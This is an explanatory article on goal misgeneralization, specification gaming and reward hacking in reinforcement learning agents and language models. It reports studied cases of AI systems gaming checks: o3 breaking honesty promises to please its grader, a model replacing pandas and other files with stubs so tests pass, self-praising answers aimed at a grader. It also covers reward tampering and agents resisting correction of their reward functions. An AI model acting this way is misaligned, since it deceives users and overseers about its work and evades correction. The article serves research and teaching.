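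An agent with no incentive to rewrite its reward function may still resist corrections to it. The first grid starts with values that favour rocks. If the agent takes into account that a corrected function would change its own later actions, it will avoid the user, preserve the wrong values and gather rocks, which is feedback tampering by the 2021 criterion. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, for instance, an agent might want to change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

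If a recommender is rewarded for clicks, its present and future reward functions both count clicks, so evaluating the future with the present function does not protect users' opinions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would make. The model could learn to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered on its own. Changing a user's opinions would then bring the recommender no extra reward, as long as the model's predictions do not include the effects of earlier posts.

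## How can a system learn the wrong goal from correct rewards?

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct and protected from tampering. This can happen when the rewards in training fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy flight-booking assistant that has no neural network. Its user, Alice, strongly prefers non-stop flights, dislikes flying at night and likes to pay less. The assistant searches for weights on cost, stops and night flying that reproduce her past bookings. It then books the flight with the highest weighted total.

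Alice's weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. But the assistant might learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked paying more and flying at night. The table compares the two sets of weights on one of Shah and colleagues' training lists and on a made-up later list.

| Flight | Total under Alice's weights | Total under the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
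| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Later: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

On the training list, the non-stop flight scores highest under both sets of weights, so the assistant can't tell from Alice's choice which set is hers. On the later list, the cheap day flight scores highest under her weights, while the expensive night flight scores highest under the wrong ones.

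Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several policies fit the training data but behave differently in other situations. Which one the system learns depends on its inductive biases and partly on chance, such as a network's random initial parameter values.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves its general result about ambiguous training environments by constructing an agent that is good at a second objective in every environment. In training, whatever is best for the second objective is also best for the intended one, so the agent scores perfectly. In some environment outside training, every choice that is best for the second objective is far from best for the intended one, so the agent fails there. The proof shows that training could produce such an agent, but not how likely this is.

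### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a reinforcement learning agent getting low reward in a changed environment because it capably pursues something else. This definition needs a way to exclude agents that just act aimlessly. The early version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), informally required that describing the agent as pursuing another objective help predict what it does.

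The 2022 version formally compared how probable a path through a grid would be for an "agent", which heads to some goal square with occasional random moves, and for a "device", a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of square in front of it. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent hypothesis explains it better.

Shah and colleagues' wider definition relies on two terms:

- A model is *capable of* a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a little extra training.
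- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if, without any tuning, one can view the behaviour as doing that task well.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it leaves open what counts as "quickly".

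An example from Shah and colleagues shows the difference between losing a skill and competently pursuing the wrong goal. An earlier project had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world full of obstacles. The correct order changed from episode to episode, and the agent earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. A partner bot that knew the order was often present, so the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent navigated as well as before but followed the anti-expert and collected penalties. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong.

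The agent that followed the anti-expert scored far worse than a random policy. Standing still or wandering would usually have earned 0 or 1, and this gap is the main reason for treating goal failures separately from breakdowns. Neither definition specifies how low the reward must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing the result of deploying an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the agent that followed the anti-expert did harm, while an agent that walks past a reward has only failed to help.

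People still apply the label loosely. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision-tree policy on a small map where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. When either is moved after training, the agent gets stuck. The study presents this as goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like the upside-down view. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would count only if the agent could still reach a moved goal but was visibly pursuing something else.

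### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization dates from 2021, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the term. It used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by touching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, though they sometimes hit the coin, apparently by accident.

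They next trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the time. In testing, they separated runs where the agent died or got stuck from runs where it reached the end but missed the coin. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the smaller the share of runs where the agent reached the end without it. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the 2022 version of the work found that 2 percent was enough to prevent this failure.

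Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained it ten times from different random starts and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes, with 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents again ran to the end. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agents' average reward hardly changed, so they had earned their points by bumping into the coin rather than looking for it. Modest variety in training fixed this too, as agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere.

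Koch and colleagues suspected that the agent learned to reach the end because "keep moving right" is so simple. They expected agents to learn a proxy more often when it is simpler than the true reward, gives more frequent feedback or is easier to predict. To remove the positional shortcut, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it always went for the star.

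### When the right goal earns slightly more

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. But a system can also keep a wrong goal when the rewards contain evidence against it.

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that collides with the agent. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. When they ran it for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. The short episodes had included some rewarded apples and had never rewarded a shield, but always preferring shields was close enough to the best policy to do adequately in training. The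 failure was partial, since the agent still collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent seeking only shields would have. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, removed the problem.

Their language-model example involved no reward. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. Each sum had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher could also handle sums with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". The dialogues fitted the rule "ask at least one question first", although the instructions in the prompt were to ask only about unknown variables.

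### Training on the situations that matter

These repairs all added situations where the goals differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how many such situations training needs and whether an algorithm can find them. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of a mouse's training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. The paper proves that, in general, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as near-optimal if the share of levels where the goals differ is no larger than the training error.

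The alternative is to minimize regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is its shortfall from the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. An imaginary adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, and training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary. For the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and the loss would no longer be small. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the best possible result against the adversary is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels, provided that the policy can observe the whole level.

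In two of the three environments tested, ordinary training on randomly sampled levels produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training. In the third, 1 percent was enough. The regret-based methods stored levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible return and trained on those more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of these methods learned the right goal at 1 percent. The strongest version also made small edits to its stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It learned the right goal in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

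That version used a program that solved each maze to find the best return, which designers usually don't have. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than random sampling in the most complex environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests. High scores were rare on distinguishing levels there, so the method underestimated the best return and failed to select the levels it needed. The method also can't replay a kind of level that never comes up, although in one variant it succeeded because edits created distinguishing levels.

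All of this assumes that designers can train the system in situations that would reveal a wrong goal, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate every relevant kind of variation. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic, when nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training, and that keeps booking restaurants after she would prefer video calls.

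### Which goal does the learner prefer?

Another approach is to predict what a given training history will produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 on one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They counted how often the agent reached each object first over 100 episodes per pair. Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between the objects in these pairs.

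The agents mostly did have consistent preferences among the objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other, as in the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs.

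Shape generally mattered more than colour. Koch and colleagues' agent had shown the opposite preference by choosing the yellow star over the red gem, so a general rule like "networks prefer shape" doesn't reliably predict what a particular system will do. Agents also kept valuing features of their first object after training on a second, even if the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about whatever was new. Swapping the two stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing. Developers also train language models in stages, but these were small networks in 8 × 8 mazes, and it is not yet clear how far the pattern applies to language models.

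### Is the goal only the observer's description?

Neither definition assumes that the coin agent represents the goal "reach the end of the level" internally or wants anything. Koch and colleagues and Shah and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which observers are justified in describing a system as pursuing a goal to the extent that the description predicts its behaviour. Shah and colleagues even attribute a misgeneralized goal to an image classifier that learned to detect snow because its training images showed wolves only in snow.

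Claims based on the definitions could turn out to be false. Any behaviour fits the goal "do exactly what it did", so Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task that the system performs almost optimally in the new setting. A good description of the goal should also predict cases that weren't used to construct it. Hiding the coin made little difference to the agent's behaviour, as expected if it was heading for the end of the level. Brown and Young's scores passed a similar test on unseen pairs.

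Several descriptions of the learned goal may still fit the agent's behavior. In most CoinRun levels, an agent trying to "reach the end wall" would take the same path as one trying to "keep moving right". In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined the network to find which parts of the screen most affected its estimate of future reward. The end wall had a large effect, and the coin sometimes did too. They concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more.

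The objection is stronger when people draw further conclusions from the word "goal". A behavioural goal is enough to conclude that the agent will miss coins, but claims that it would plan to protect that goal or hide it from its designers depend on what the system represents.

### Language models and the grader's approval

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave much more widely. In both, the model generalizes from its training in an unintended way. But a designer who wants a harmless model and trains it on harmful advice has not given it correct feedback, which Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

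*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, describes a closer parallel to the coin. It considers a "reward-seeker", a model that learns to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that follows the developers' intentions.

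To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

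| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. On the early version, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original level. They may have made honesty more salient in general, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the rates themselves. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the parties disagreed about matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew on average over training, though not equally in every evaluation. Its choices changed much less when the disagreement was between two other parties.

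These results go beyond the coin experiments because changing the model's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it. But the experiment didn't establish that the graders in o3's original training were always right, and a faulty grader would have rewarded o3 for putting the grader's verdict ahead of the real task. It is therefore uncertain whether this tendency came from correct rewards, which makes these results weaker evidence than the coin experiments that correct rewards can teach the wrong goal.

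The remedy that worked for the coin may also fail for a model that pursues its graders' approval. Researchers could move the coin away from the end of the level and reward only the agents that followed it. But every new training task has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict will get full reward on that task too. More varied tasks can teach such a model more about what graders reward without penalizing it for pursuing their approval.

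## Which cases fall between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization?

The usual way to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization is to look at the feedback the system actually received in training. The failure is specification gaming if that feedback was wrong, and goal misgeneralization if it was right but fitted several goals and the system competently pursued one that nobody wanted. Shah and colleagues describe this as the difference between incorrect and underspecified feedback.

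Many failures are easy to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Presumably the evaluators approved of some persuasive wrong answers, so the feedback was wrong. By contrast, the agent that ran past the coin had earned reward only for touching it, so its feedback was correct.

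### What counts as wrong feedback

In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team proposed a strict standard under which training feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The standard ignores the system's reasons, so rewarding a good answer counts as good feedback even if the system is hiding bad intentions. The team acknowledged the awkward consequence that a single wrong label in a huge training set makes any later failure count as specification gaming, even if that label made no difference.

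The test concerns the feedback given in training, not the feedback the reward function would give elsewhere. Suppose the designer of the coin game had mistakenly written a reward for reaching the end wall. Because the coin was always at the wall in training, this reward would have been given at the same moments as the coin reward and produced the same agent. Under this test, both versions are goal misgeneralization. But by the shortcut in Richard Ngo's post *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the wall version is a fault in the objective, because its reward function gives full reward to an agent that runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecified reward can cause similar failures if the proxy works well in training and breaks down elsewhere.

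The feedback test requires relatively little of designers. One reader of the DeepMind proposal objected that good feedback might be impossible, because any feedback system relies on observations and a capable AI could fake them. A team member replied that requiring a physical process to give the right number in every possible situation was far too stringent. The test avoids that requirement by covering only the training data, although someone still has to check that nothing faked the observations there.

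### Is the training environment part of the specification?

The designers of the coin game chose the levels as well as the reward. DeepMind's post on specification gaming counts "the choice of training environment" as part of the task specification. On that reading, always putting the coin at the right-hand wall was a specification error, because the reward and the levels together described "reach the end" and "get the coin" equally well.

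The forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* takes this reading furthest. It claims that if training optimizes successfully, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer alignment failure. In its example, evolution is the training process and fitness is the objective, which makes masturbation an inner alignment failure and birth control an outer one. The reasoning seems to be that masturbation was already possible in the environment where people evolved, so selection had not fully optimized for fitness even there, whereas modern contraception came later. By the same reasoning, the coin agent's failure is an outer one, because running to the end was a perfect policy in training. The shield-hoarding agent's failure may be partly an inner one, because ignoring shields once the monsters had gone would have earned slightly more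 reward even in its short training episodes.

The narrower reading treats the reward as the specification, and a reward for touching the coin is correct wherever the coin lies. This reading directs attention to why the learner settled on the wall. The broader reading directs attention to the levels, which designers can change much more easily than a network's inductive biases. But under the broader reading, hardly any failures count as goal misgeneralization, because such failures occur where training did not adequately separate the intended goal from the one learned. Shah and colleagues list conditions that stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war and of practical quantum computing. If a correct specification had to vary all of these, every specification would be incorrect, so the label would do little to distinguish one specification from another.

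The coin agent also fits DeepMind's definition of specification gaming poorly, because the definition requires behaviour that satisfies the literal objective, and an agent that misses the coin earns no reward. Victoria Krakovna and Jonathan Uesato worked on both the DeepMind post that gives this definition and the later paper in which Shah and colleagues argue that a system can learn the wrong goal under a correct specification. Krakovna and Uesato therefore probably did not mean the broad definition to include such cases.

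Google DeepMind's later paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) offers a sensible compromise by tracing both failures to the specification, which is incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization. The coin levels can then count as a defect in the specification even if the agent's behaviour does not count as specification gaming.

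In the Google DeepMind paper, "underspecified" describes training data that fit more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "under-specification" for an objective that leaves something out, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. It says that goal *misspecification* is often due to this kind of omission, and it attributes goal misgeneralization to limited training data.

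### InstructGPT and noisy labels

InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting is hard to classify mainly because information is missing. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided because one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers had disagreed about such answers. They also show that GPT-3, the model that OpenAI trained further to make InstructGPT, continued the same prompt with more questions, including how to get away with murder. The later training therefore probably taught the model to answer informatively, whichever questions it learned this from.

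Disagreement among labellers affects the scores a reward model learns. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer a detailed answer to a refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits their choices will score the detailed answer ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than the refusal.

| Labellers who prefer the harmful answer | Its score minus the refusal's | Likely source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
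| 70% | +0.85 | Training rewarded it |
| 50% | 0 | Training on other questions |
| 30% | −0.85 | Training on other questions, despite a penalty here |

The top row is specification gaming, and the bottom row looks like goal misgeneralization. But under the strict standard, all three rows are specification gaming, because some labellers approved of the harmful answer in each. Recovering the original labels would show which row is closest to the truth, but we would still have to decide how much noise feedback can contain and still count as correct. There may also have been so few harmful questions that their labels hardly affected the model.

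*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites InstructGPT as a conjectured case of goal misgeneralization "rather than reward misspecification". The available evidence is not enough to confirm this. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking in specific cases.

### Wrong rewards from correct labels

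A system trained with a reward model learns in two stages, and the feedback can be correct in only one of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model can become a poor proxy even when every label it learned from was correct.

Alice's flight-booking assistant shows how this could happen. It wrongly inferred from her real choices that she liked expensive night flights, which was goal misgeneralization. Suppose developers then use its learned weights as the reward function for a second booking agent. This agent gets more reward for an expensive night flight than for a cheap day flight, so it learns to book the night flight. The second agent's failure is specification gaming because its feedback was wrong, even though Alice's choices never misrepresented her preferences.

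DeepMind's post likewise treats poor generalization by a reward model as a source of misspecification. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* treats systematic bias in a reward model as a source of goal misgeneralization when the reward model is the policy's own and the policy plans with it. The two classifications are compatible because a faulty reward model gives wrong feedback when it is used to train a system, and acts as a wrong goal when a system uses it to choose actions.

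### When training never ends

The feedback test also assumes a boundary between training and whatever comes afterwards. Tree Gridworld, an environment built by Shah and colleagues, has no such boundary. The agent starts with ten trees on a 10 × 10 grid, earns 1 for each tree it chops down, and keeps learning without ever starting afresh. If n trees remain, and n is less than ten, the probability that a new one appears is

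r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

This is about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose until it had cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment it was running in. It then got almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to chop readily only when at least seven trees were standing. In other runs, where new trees could not appear on an empty grid, the agent never recovered.

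To apply their definition, Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Just before the collapse, getting better at chopping had always increased the agent's reward, so the data were consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The agent's behaviour was closer to the second. Soon afterwards, the bare grids became training data too, and the agent learned from them. Where recovery was possible, one could equally say that the agent had not finished learning.

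It is also debatable whether the feedback was correct. The agent earned 1 for chopping the last tree, which a competent, well-motivated agent would have left standing. That reward was wrong if judged on its own, but right if judged by the total over time, because the loss of later rewards outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues judge by the total when they call sustainable chopping the optimal policy, which assumes that later rewards carry enough weight. If the designers had set the discount factor γ close to zero, clearing the grid could have been optimal, and the fault would have been in the objective.

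### When both causes contribute

The DeepMind team that proposed the strict standard regarded specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as causes that can occur together. The team reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Five of these, along with the team's own consensus account, substantially involved both causes and ended with a system that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend.

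A small change to how an AI is rewarded can add a second possible cause to its failure, as two versions of a hypothetical story show. In both, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. In the 2022 version by Shah and colleagues, programmers compare pull requests and choose the one that better implements a feature. The AI learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, which the paper presents as goal misgeneralization. In 2025, Shah and colleagues make the reward depend on how many pull requests people deploy, including ones with subtle faults. The AI learns much the same goal, but the paper lists both incorrect training inputs and flawed "cognition" as possible reasons. Shah and colleagues caution that these categories may not be clearly separable.

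The paper analyses sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the same way. Raters may have rated answers higher when they matched their own views, and part of the model may infer a user's opinion and adjust its answer accordingly. The raters' feedback could well have produced this behaviour in the model, so both explanations can be true. Ngo's view that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does suits such cases better than a forced choice between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

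One critic of the DeepMind review doubted that a catastrophe required a power-seeking system. Training on human ratings already rewards answers that mislead people, so it could produce deceptive habits in a system that has no hidden plan. A member of the team replied that a system that never reasons about deceiving people would ask openly for help with its harmful plans, and people would stop it. The team member guessed that a catastrophe from misalignment was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. The critic expected a fairly modest advantage in intelligence to be enough to disempower humanity, and thought deceptive habits might not show up as explicit thoughts about deception. Choosing between the two labels would not settle their disagreement, which is largely about how future systems will work.

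Other critics object to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems at all. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes Alex Turner's case against a common strategy. The strategy is to capture what we want in a loss function (a score that training minimizes), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. His objection counts more against the strategy than against using the terms for diagnosis. A grader that accepts hard-coded answers might still teach a model to sort, so training can succeed even if the reward does not fully express what the designers want.

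The forum post *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* raises a problem that does affect diagnosis. It describes an AI that earns reward for correct answers, then kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged this, which suggests the reward was faulty, but rewarding correct answers seems right for a question-answering task. The feedback test makes the case easier to diagnose, because if the AI had no opportunity to kidnap anyone in training, the missing penalty never produced a wrong reward there.

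### Reward tampering as goal misgeneralization

Bengio and colleagues suggest that reward tampering "can be thought of as a kind of goal misgeneralization". They imagine an AI that has no chance to tamper during training but later comes to understand that, whenever it did well, a computer wrote a high number to a memory location. The goals "do what people ask" and "get a high number into that location" both fit this history, but they lead to different behaviour once the AI can write to the location itself. They compare the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, then grows into a grizzly and realizes it can take the fish from its trainer's hands.

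In the sorting task, this would require a grader that the model could not alter during training and that gave a 1 only to functions that sort any list. Learning to sort and learning to make the grader record a 1 would then lead to the same behavior in training, as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did. If the model later gains access to the grader's files, it will keep writing functions that sort if that is what it learned to do, but it may replace the grading script if it learned to make the grader record a 1.

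This reading holds only if the training rewards were correct. If the model had replaced the script during training and received a reward of 1 for it, the reward channel had failed and training had reinforced tampering directly. The model must also still be able to sort, and its behaviour must amount to competent pursuit of the recorded reward. A model that corrupts the script by accident may have tampered in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but it does not meet this last condition.

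Bengio and colleagues also call tampering the uniquely "correct" way for the AI to generalize. They cite a result that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward tampers. The same behaviour can be both correct and a misgeneralization because the two descriptions use different standards. Tampering is a mistake if the standard is the task people had in mind, but not if the standard is maximizing the recorded reward. On the second view, the fault lies in making that reward the objective. Everitt and colleagues take this view when they treat tampering as an outer alignment problem.

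The optimality result does not show that training would produce an AI that tampers. The training history fits both goals, so the AI might not learn to pursue the recorded number. To predict behaviour from optimality, Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the reward it anticipates, even if no reward ever arrives in deployment. Turner disputes that assumption for agents trained with policy gradients. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that an AI that had never tampered would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to anticipate that tampering would work.

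### Missing facts or a defective distinction?

We can test whether these cases show a defect in the distinction by imagining a complete record of training, including every label, reward and file change. For InstructGPT, that record might well be enough to decide the case. For a system that tampers, it would show whether tampering had ever earned reward, and so whether the feedback is consistent with goal misgeneralization.

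A training record would not settle how to classify the coin agent, because people already know what its levels and rewards were and disagree only about what "specification" covers. Nor would a record settle the other cases until someone had decided which of the two booking systems to classify, or whether to judge the tree-chopping agent's rewards individually or in total. The question "was the feedback wrong?" leaves these choices open, and a writer can resolve them by stating which choice they made.

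Noisy feedback is a more serious difficulty, because there is no agreed amount of error above which a failure counts as specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. The problem may also be common in practice. Shah and colleagues designed three of their five main examples and found the other two "in the wild", including InstructGPT. For a system trained on thousands of human judgements, the share of labels that favoured the bad behaviour is more informative than either term.

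## What does "reward hacking" mean when said of a language model?

We can count the labels that favoured a behaviour only if there were labels and somebody kept them. People who say that a language model "reward-hacked" often have only a transcript of it working on a task, sometimes from a test that had no part in its training. Amodei and colleagues used the same term in 2016, but in a different situation.

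The researchers who trained the boat wanted it to finish the race, but they never told it to, and only the points affected its policy. A language model gets its task in words. Someone who wants a date function repaired writes a request, and may add that the model must leave the tests alone. The model can therefore go against an explicit instruction, which the boat could not do. It may also have information about how somebody will check its work, because the prompt describes the check or the test file is in the same folder.

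Writers use "reward hacking" when a system exploits a training reward that differs from what the developers want, as in the boat race. They also use it when a system exploits a check on a particular task that differs from the instructions in the prompt.

### Two senses of the term

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, separates the two senses. It calls one "misspecified-reward exploitation" or, more plainly, training-reward exploitation. In this sense, reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour that scores highly under the reward function R, although the developers would have preferred R to score it lower. If one can define a true reward R′, the model M does well under R but not under R′. The post therefore treats this kind of reward hacking as a property of M, R and R′ together, which nobody can diagnose from the model's output alone.

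The other sense is task gaming, in which a model cheats or takes shortcuts on a task specified in the prompt. A reader can recognize this behaviour in a transcript without knowing how the model was trained. In one of the post's examples, a model knows that another language model will grade its answer, so it inserts a sentence saying that the answer deserves a high score. In another, a user asks for a haiku and says it will be graded on its syllables and the number of nature words. The reply has a perfect syllable count and consists entirely of nature words: "tree" five times, then a string of "sky", "river" and "mountain", then "leaf" five times.

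| | Training-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | The reward function used in training | A measure the model knows about, such as test cases |
| Whose intention the behaviour fails | The developers' | The user's |
| Did training optimize the model against this proxy? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What an investigator needs | The training reward and the developers' wishes | The prompt and the transcript |

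The goblins in OpenAI's models were a case of training-reward exploitation without task gaming. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality, in which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy replies made up 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other replies. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. A user who asks for a recipe and gets one that mentions a goblin still has the recipe they asked for, and a single transcript would show only an odd figure of speech.

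Task gaming can also occur without a faulty training reward. The LessWrong post cites work in which models learned to hard-code answers even though every outcome label in training was correct, and other work in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it reward hack more. It also mentions speculation that sound rewards taught frontier models to be persistent, and that this persistence carried over into cheating.

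The two senses often coincide. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, describes a case from an OpenAI training run in which the model had to edit code until all the unit tests passed. One task was to repair a code base that had broken during a reorganization. When pandas, a widely used data library, raised an error, the model wrote an empty stand-in for it. It then replaced 19 other files with stand-ins until every test passed. The transcript alone is enough to identify this as task gaming. Because it happened in training, with the tests as the check, it was also a way to earn reward.

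According to the LessWrong post, a shared name may lead people to assume a shared cause and take any cheating on a task as proof of a bad training reward. The post also argues that the dangers differ. It considers task gaming on its own more of a nuisance than an immediate threat, with an important exception for models that do alignment research. Such a model might report that a new method improved a tested model's safety scores but omit that the tested model had also become better at noticing tests. This kind of cheating is harder to spot than a deleted file. Exploiting a training reward can produce anything from harmless verbal tics to deception and power-seeking, which the post considers far more worrying than cheating on tasks.

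The post's author acknowledges that the distinction nearly disappears for a reward-seeker, a model that works out how its training reward is assigned and cares about getting it. Earning the reward is then itself a task, and the model may cheat at it. In March 2026, the author knew of no observed reward-seekers. Four months later, Højmark and colleagues reported that o3 had increasingly sided with its grader as training went on, which weakens the author's reason for keeping the senses apart. OpenAI has also published reasoning in which a model speculated about how its answer would be scored and referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". OpenAI remarked that this makes it unclear whether to call the behavior awareness of evaluation or gaming the training.

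### What does a deleted test score highly on?

The LessWrong post credits Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, with an earlier version of this distinction. In 2025, Byrnes objected to people calling o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". He argued that in the older examples, some objective gives the result a high score. The boat gets a high reward for going in circles, and an evolved program gets a high fitness. But if o3 is debugging a user's code and deletes a unit test, Byrnes asked, which objective does this score highly on? It can't be the user's opinion of the work, because the user did not want cheating, and it isn't the literal request, because deleting tests is not debugging. If the user had also written "Don't cheat", the model would be doing the opposite of its specification.

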